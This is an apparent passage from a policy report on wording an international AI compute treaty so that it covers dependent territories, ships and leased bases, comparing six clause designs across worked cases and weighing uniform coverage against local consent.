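A list of the territories a treaty covers does not settle which ships it covers. If Britain ratified an AI treaty for the United Kingdom alone, and the treaty covered ships flying a party's flag, a ship registered in the Cayman Islands would be British but would belong to a register in a territory outside the treaty. Britain might argue that the treaty did not apply to the ship because of where it was registered, while other parties might argue that it did because of the ship's flag.

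The practical risk is small so far. In 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines agreed with an energy firm to develop a floating data centre of 20 to 73 MW on a converted ship, with operations planned for 2027. At 2.3 kilowatts per chip, 73 MW could power about 32,000 chips. The ship would stay moored at a port, so the port's government could regulate it like a building on land.

A ship training models on the high seas would be harder to police, because normally only its flag state could act. An operator who wanted to avoid British jurisdiction could choose the flag of a state outside the treaty. Nobody seems to be doing this. The ship would need its own fuel for months and could exchange only limited data by satellite.

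### Are states outside the treaty the larger gap?

For training, the figures support the objection that attention to territories is misplaced because states that refuse to join would leave a far larger gap. The electricity systems of Jersey, Gibraltar, Bermuda, Guam and Greenland total less than 900 MW. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a single 5,000 MW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. If the Emirates stayed outside a licensing treaty, extending the treaty to all five territories would do little to make up for that.

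As in tax, the largest gap would be states that had not joined the treaty. A developer that wanted only a few servers could also put them in one of those states. Drafters with limited time should therefore spend most of it getting the states with the most computing to join.

The sceptic's argument is weaker for Greenland and Hong Kong. Greenland could have enough power for a leading site in the 2030s, and Hong Kong already has the power, the port and the companies to matter. Leaving out either one would create a gap about as large as leaving out a mid-sized state. The sceptic also assumes that an excluded territory is no more useful to a developer than a non-party state of the same size, but the chip export rules suggest otherwise. A territory can offer British courts and easy access to American chips, and few states outside the treaty could offer both.

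Some gaps would also be much harder to close than others. The Emirates would have to decide to join, and other governments might have to offer them a great deal in return. Britain, Denmark and China would already be negotiating, and they could agree to cover their territories before any of those territories had a data centre to protect. Gibraltar and Greenland could each have one within a few years.

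## How an AI treaty could be worded to cover territories

Drafters could close most territorial gaps in an AI treaty with two or three sentences, but the leading proposals do not contain them. For large chip clusters, the most reliable wording covers every place under a party's jurisdiction or control and does not let any party exclude a territory. It is harder to decide whether Britain or Denmark should accept such a clause on behalf of people who govern themselves and may not want it.

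### What current proposals say

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Parties would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

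These limits are low enough for very small places to matter. Gibraltar's power station probably has enough spare capacity to run about 16,000 recent chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 17 hours.

Article I of the draft requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". The training limits and the register apply to anyone, or any cluster, "within its jurisdiction". MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) describes the same scope. Gibraltar is under British jurisdiction, so on a plain reading Britain would have to apply the limits there. But none of the fifteen articles mentions dependent territories or explains how a state signs or ratifies, and Britain could reply, as it could have over chemical weapons before 2005, that its ratification covers only the territories it names.

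Scher and colleagues modelled parts of their draft AI treaty on two older treaties that cover more places. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections cover material used in activities on a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere". The commentary on the AI draft quotes the Chemical Weapons Convention's phrase "jurisdiction or control", but the draft's article on inspections omits it and requires "the nation in which the site is present" to grant access within 24 hours. At Guantánamo Bay, that nation would arguably be Cuba, which cannot enter the base.

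This may be an oversight. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law" and expect experts to revise the text.

The MIRI draft deals with one place that could not easily join the treaty, Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made. International nuclear inspectors already work there under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Such a side agreement might also let inspectors into the Falkland Islands without requiring Britain or Argentina to give up its claim.

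*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". The organisation would check that a jurisdiction had put agreed standards into law and could enforce them. Those standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 chips. Participating states would refuse AI products from uncertified jurisdictions and could stop selling chips to them.

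"Jurisdiction" could mean Britain together with all its territories, or each legal system separately. Trager and colleagues do not say which in their account of certification, and two of the organisations they use as models treat territories in opposite ways. The 1944 convention behind the International Civil Aviation Organization defines a state's territory to include all land under its sovereignty, so Britain is responsible for air safety in Bermuda. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, assesses territories individually. From 2021 to 2023, its list of places under increased monitoring included the Cayman Islands but not the United Kingdom.

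Separate certificates would probably suit AI better. If Britain's certificate covered Gibraltar automatically, a data centre there could sell to certified markets even if Gibraltar had no AI regulator. If Gibraltar needed its own certificate, it would have to pass a law and show that it could enforce that law. Trager and colleagues note that certification needs no new treaty powers, so a territory could qualify through its own legislation without waiting for Britain to extend a treaty to it.

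### Six ways to write the clause

Drafters have at least six options. In the illustrative wording below, the treaty always covers each party's metropolitan territory.

| Design | Sample wording | If a party says nothing about a territory |
|---|---|---|
| Entire territory | "This treaty applies to all territory for whose foreign relations a party is responsible. No party may exclude any of it, in its ratification or otherwise." | The treaty covers it |
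| Opt-in | "A party may at any time declare that this treaty applies to one of its dependent territories." | The treaty does not cover it |
| Opt-out with a deadline | "A party may exclude a dependent territory only by a notice with reasons, sent when it joins. The exclusion ends after two years." | The treaty covers it |
| Jurisdiction or control | "Each party shall apply this treaty in every place under its jurisdiction or control, whether or not its ratification names that place." | The treaty covers it |
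| Nationals and companies | "Each party shall apply this treaty to its nationals, to companies formed in its metropolitan or dependent territories, and to their subsidiaries, wherever they act." | The treaty covers some people and companies there, but not the place |
| Separate protocol | "A state responsible, in law or in fact, for territory outside its metropolitan territory may join this protocol. It shall then apply the treaty there." | The treaty does not cover it until the state joins the protocol |

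An entire-territory clause is the easiest to understand, and the words "in its ratification or otherwise" stop Britain from using its normal practice to get around the clause. However, Britain might delay joining until every territory had a law ready, and the treaty would not bind the United Kingdom in the meantime.

The opt-in design, which works much like Article 32 of the AI Convention, avoids that delay but can leave a territory out indefinitely. A deadline for opting out puts the burden on the government that wants an exclusion. The deadline works only if having a separate legal system does not count as a reason for exclusion, since a party could otherwise exclude nearly all its territories for two years.

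The phrase "jurisdiction or control" is the best of the six for covering military bases and occupied land. Drafters shouldn't combine it with a clause that lets states freely choose which territories the treaty covers, because a court could decide, as the European Court of Human Rights did, that a state's choice prevails.

A clause on nationals and companies is mainly useful for work that people direct from a distance. A separate protocol, like Tlatelolco's, suits disputed territories, but it requires every state with territories to ratify two documents, which can take decades.

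### The six designs applied to five cases

An AI treaty could, for example, give each party two duties. The party would have to register every cluster of more than 1,000 AI chips in the places the treaty covers. It would also have to prohibit people and companies in those places from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, wherever the chips are. These thresholds come from the two proposals above.

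Assume that Britain, China, Cuba, Malaysia and the United States have joined, while the United Arab Emirates has not. Britain has ratified for the United Kingdom alone, and China has not mentioned Hong Kong. The five cases are:

- A Gibraltar company runs a data centre there with 100,000 chips.
- A developer with a parent company in the Cayman Islands trains a model in Malaysia through a Malaysian subsidiary.
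- A Jersey company's staff, all British citizens working in Jersey, rent chips in the Emirates.
- An American company runs a cluster for the US armed forces at Guantánamo Bay.
- A university laboratory in Hong Kong has 1,500 chips.

The table lists which state has to enforce the treaty in each case.

| Design | Gibraltar | Cayman parent | Jersey team | Guantánamo Bay | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
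| Entire territory | Britain | Malaysia | Britain, over the team | Cuba, which cannot enter | China |
| Opt-in | None until Britain extends the treaty | Malaysia | None until Britain extends the treaty | Cuba, which cannot enter | None until China extends the treaty |
| Opt-out with a deadline | Britain, unless it has excluded Gibraltar | Malaysia | Britain, unless it has excluded Jersey | Cuba, which cannot enter | China, unless it has excluded Hong Kong |
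| Jurisdiction or control | Britain | Malaysia | Britain, over the team | United States | China |
| Nationals and companies | Britain | Malaysia and Britain | Britain, over the team | United States, and Cuba on paper | China, over its nationals but not the cluster |
| Separate protocol | Britain, if it joins the protocol | Malaysia | Britain, if it joins the protocol | United States, if it joins the protocol, and Cuba on paper | China, if it joins the protocol |

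Even a clause that applied an AI treaty to each party's entire territory, with no exclusions, would bind Cuba rather than the United States at Guantánamo Bay, because the land is Cuban. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, propose limits on frontier AI that outsiders can verify and audit, but Cuba could not let an auditor into the base. The 1903 lease gives the United States "complete jurisdiction and control" there, so a treaty that covered places under a party's jurisdiction or control would put the duty on the United States, which can admit auditors.

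In the Cayman case, Malaysia has to act under every design, because the chips and the company doing the training are both in Malaysia. Extending the treaty to the Cayman Islands would change very little. If Malaysia had not joined the treaty, only the clause on nationals and companies would cover the training run, and only because it mentions subsidiaries. Britain would then have to make a Cayman regulator supervise work in Malaysia, where the regulator's inspectors would have no right of entry.

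A clause about territory can cover a training run in the Emirates because the example treaty's limit applies to people and companies in Jersey rather than to the chips. Article IV of the MIRI draft similarly bars "any entity within its jurisdiction" from training above the threshold. If drafters wrote "training runs on its territory" instead, the Jersey team could use the Emirati chips freely, even under an entire-territory clause. Even with the better wording, Britain could not inspect the data centre, so it would have to rely on bank records, emails and informants.

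Scher and colleagues go further for banned research, giving the example of a company in one jurisdiction that hires someone in another to operate chips in a third. Each treaty party involved must stop the part that happens in its jurisdiction, including funding, hosting and supplying the chips. An article on training runs could use the same list, which would also cover a Jersey bank that paid for the Emirati chips.

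The Hong Kong laboratory example shows two drafting gaps in the clause on nationals and companies. China would have to stop its own nationals there from training a banned model, but not a visiting Canadian. A university is not a company in the ordinary sense, so nobody would have to register the chips. Replacing "companies" with "organisations" would close the second gap.

China might also refuse to join a protocol for states with outlying territories. In 1972 it had Hong Kong and Macao removed from the UN's list of colonial territories, because it regarded them as Chinese land under foreign administration. A protocol for "any part of a party that has its own legal system" would be easier for China to accept.

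"Jurisdiction or control" is the best of the six wordings on its own, because in all five cases it puts the duty on a government that can carry it out. Adding the clause on nationals and organisations would also cover a British team that moved from Jersey to Dubai.

A rule about where clusters may be located can partly serve the same purpose. The MIRI draft requires that inspectors have physical access to registered clusters, for example by being able to reach each one within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. South Georgia has no airport and is days from the Falklands by ship. A strict version of this rule would in effect ban large clusters there, provided the treaty covered the island.

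### Trade limits on uncovered places

Any of the six designs would be stronger if parties refused to trade with places the treaty did not cover. A clause could read: "No party shall supply AI chips to, or buy AI services from, any place where this treaty does not apply, including an excluded part of a party's territory." Without the final phrase, a company in an excluded territory could claim to be part of a member state.

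The MIRI draft leaves unclear whether a territory excluded from the treaty counts as part of a party. It would normally deny chip sales to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State" and approve sales within or between parties. If the United Kingdom joined without Gibraltar, a seller could argue that Gibraltar is British and therefore inside a party, while a customs officer could reply that it is not part of the United Kingdom. Basing the rule on where the treaty applies would settle the question.

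In the worked example, trade limits would matter most under the opt-in design. The Gibraltar company could not buy 100,000 chips while Britain left the territory out, and the Hong Kong laboratory could not replace its old chips. The Jersey team would be affected later, because the Emirates would also lose its supply. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the team would gradually have fewer chips to rent.

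Trager and colleagues suggest strengthening the trade limits by certifying only states that have put them into their own law. A government would then have to take a deliberate step to avoid enforcing the limits, whereas sanctions usually depend on the political will to impose them. This would help with small territories, because few ministers would start a trade dispute with a friendly government over a territory such as Bermuda. But this version would probably take more political will to launch, and it could unravel if a key state left.

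Trade limits are much less effective against software, which Trager and colleagues accept is harder to control than goods. The limits also cannot keep out chips that a territory already has. Britain and China should therefore say how they will treat their territories before the treaty takes effect, so that companies cannot stockpile chips there first.

### The case for uniform coverage

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt "must extend to all countries", because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If they are right about the danger, a treaty that covers 99% of the world's chips could still fail.

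Small territories would also become more important over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years (100,000 ÷ 3⁵). Their draft restricts research partly to slow this trend, but some progress would probably continue. A territory too small to matter when Britain ratifies the treaty might matter before Britain extends the treaty to it.

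Another argument against a local veto is that a dangerous model puts people everywhere at risk. Voters in Bermuda could accept a risky project for the jobs and tax revenue, but people in Jamaica or Japan would share the danger without having had a vote. On this view, a local veto does not respect self-government, because it lets one community decide for all the others. The same reasoning applies to nerve gas, which hardly anyone would argue Bermuda should be free to allow.

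A territory need not lose much income if the treaty applies everywhere. The MIRI draft bans large training runs but lets companies run existing models in monitored data centres. Greenland could therefore sell its hydropower to one of these data centres, and would find it easier to buy the chips if the treaty covered it.

### The case for local consent

Bermudians elect a parliament that makes their laws on companies and energy, but they elect nobody to the British Parliament. If the British government applied an AI treaty to them against their wishes, ministers they could not vote out would decide what they may build on their own land. Voters in Texas or Bavaria who dislike a treaty at least helped to elect the government that ratified it.

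Supporters of consent can cite Article 73 of the UN Charter, which applies to states that administer territories "whose peoples have not yet attained a full measure of self-government". These states must treat the inhabitants' interests as "paramount", develop self-government and "take due account of the political aspirations of the peoples". Taking back control of industrial policy from a territory's elected parliament is hard to reconcile with the duty to develop self-government.

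The MIRI draft would make the problem worse. Its Executive Council, which at first would include only the United States and China, could amend the agreement by consensus, and the changes would bind every other party. Greenland could then face new limits on its data centres that neither its own government nor Denmark's had approved. Larger countries could also be bound by changes they had not approved, but they could withdraw on 12 months' notice, whereas Greenland could not withdraw without Denmark.

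Consent also has practical value, because an unwilling government can pass the required law and then neglect to pay for a regulator.

### Weighing the two

Article 73 of the UN Charter supports a duty to consult a territory's inhabitants better than it supports giving them a veto. It makes their interests paramount and requires "due account" of their wishes, but it does not require their agreement to a treaty. It also commits the administering state to "further international peace and security", which a limit on dangerous AI might do. The article covers only some dependent territories. The UN lists 17 under it, ten of them British, including Bermuda, Gibraltar and the Cayman Islands. Jersey, Greenland and Hong Kong are not on the list.

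In the 1950 debate over the human rights covenants, Britain argued that territories should consent before being covered, while many former colonies wanted the covenants to cover all territories. But the covenants gave rights to people under colonial rule. An AI treaty would mostly restrict what people in territories could do, so their consent arguably matters more than it did for the covenants.

The democratic objection is also stronger for some territories than others. Greenland elects two members of the Danish parliament, and New Caledonia elects two members of France's National Assembly. This gives them little influence, but more than Bermuda and Gibraltar, which elect no members of the UK Parliament.

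The argument for uniform coverage is strongest for the ban on dangerous training runs, because a breach could harm people everywhere and the ban is little burden where nobody plans such a run. The argument is weaker for the treaty's other duties. Bermuda could reasonably decide for itself which body keeps the register, what fees it charges and whether its own courts or a British official authorises inspections. A treaty could therefore apply the ban to every territory from the first day and allow up to two years for the other duties. Britain could already divide the duties this way by enacting the ban by Order in Council, as it did for chemical weapons, and leaving the regulator to local law.

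### Possible compromises

Territories would benefit most from taking part in the negotiations while the text can still be changed. Governments could give them seats without votes, which the Crown Dependencies lacked when Britain joined the Pacific trade agreement. Hong Kong, Macao and the Faroe Islands have such seats at the International Maritime Organization as associate members. The MIRI draft lets its Executive Council invite other parties to its discussions, but a territory is not a party, so the article would need to mention territories separately.

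Governments could also pay for the treaty work a small administration cannot manage. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, the international organisation would monitor companies directly if the state with jurisdiction over them asked, and that state would still impose any penalties. Bermuda would then not need its own AI engineers, but the rules would have to specify whether Bermuda or Britain makes the request. Aviation already has a similar arrangement, in which a subsidiary of Britain's aviation regulator has since 2003 overseen air safety in Overseas Territories that cannot do so themselves.

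The funding terms also need careful wording. Under the MIRI draft, members of the Executive Council would pay for the central body, but each party would pay for its own agency and inspections. If drafters added a fund for developing countries, Montserrat might not qualify, because Britain would be the party to the treaty.

Provisional application would let a treaty take effect in a territory while the territory's parliament was still deciding. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows states to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, and an AI treaty could allow the same for territories for, say, two years. Drafters would have to state what happens when that period ends. Britain signed the 1994 Energy Charter Treaty with a declaration that applied it provisionally in Gibraltar, then ratified it without Gibraltar. In 2005 an arbitral tribunal held that the treaty still applied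 there provisionally, which let a Gibraltar company pursue its claim against Kyrgyzstan.

A territory could also keep the right to refuse to be covered for as long as leaving it out did no harm. The treaty might let Britain exclude Pitcairn while the island had no cluster of more than 1,000 chips and nobody had applied to build one. The exclusion would end automatically when a developer filed a planning application for such a cluster, which would normally leave a year or more to pass a law before the chips arrived. Gibraltar could not be excluded this way if its rules already treated the Pelagos proposal as an application. The duty to register clusters would have to apply everywhere from the start, because somebody would still have to report new ones in excluded territories.
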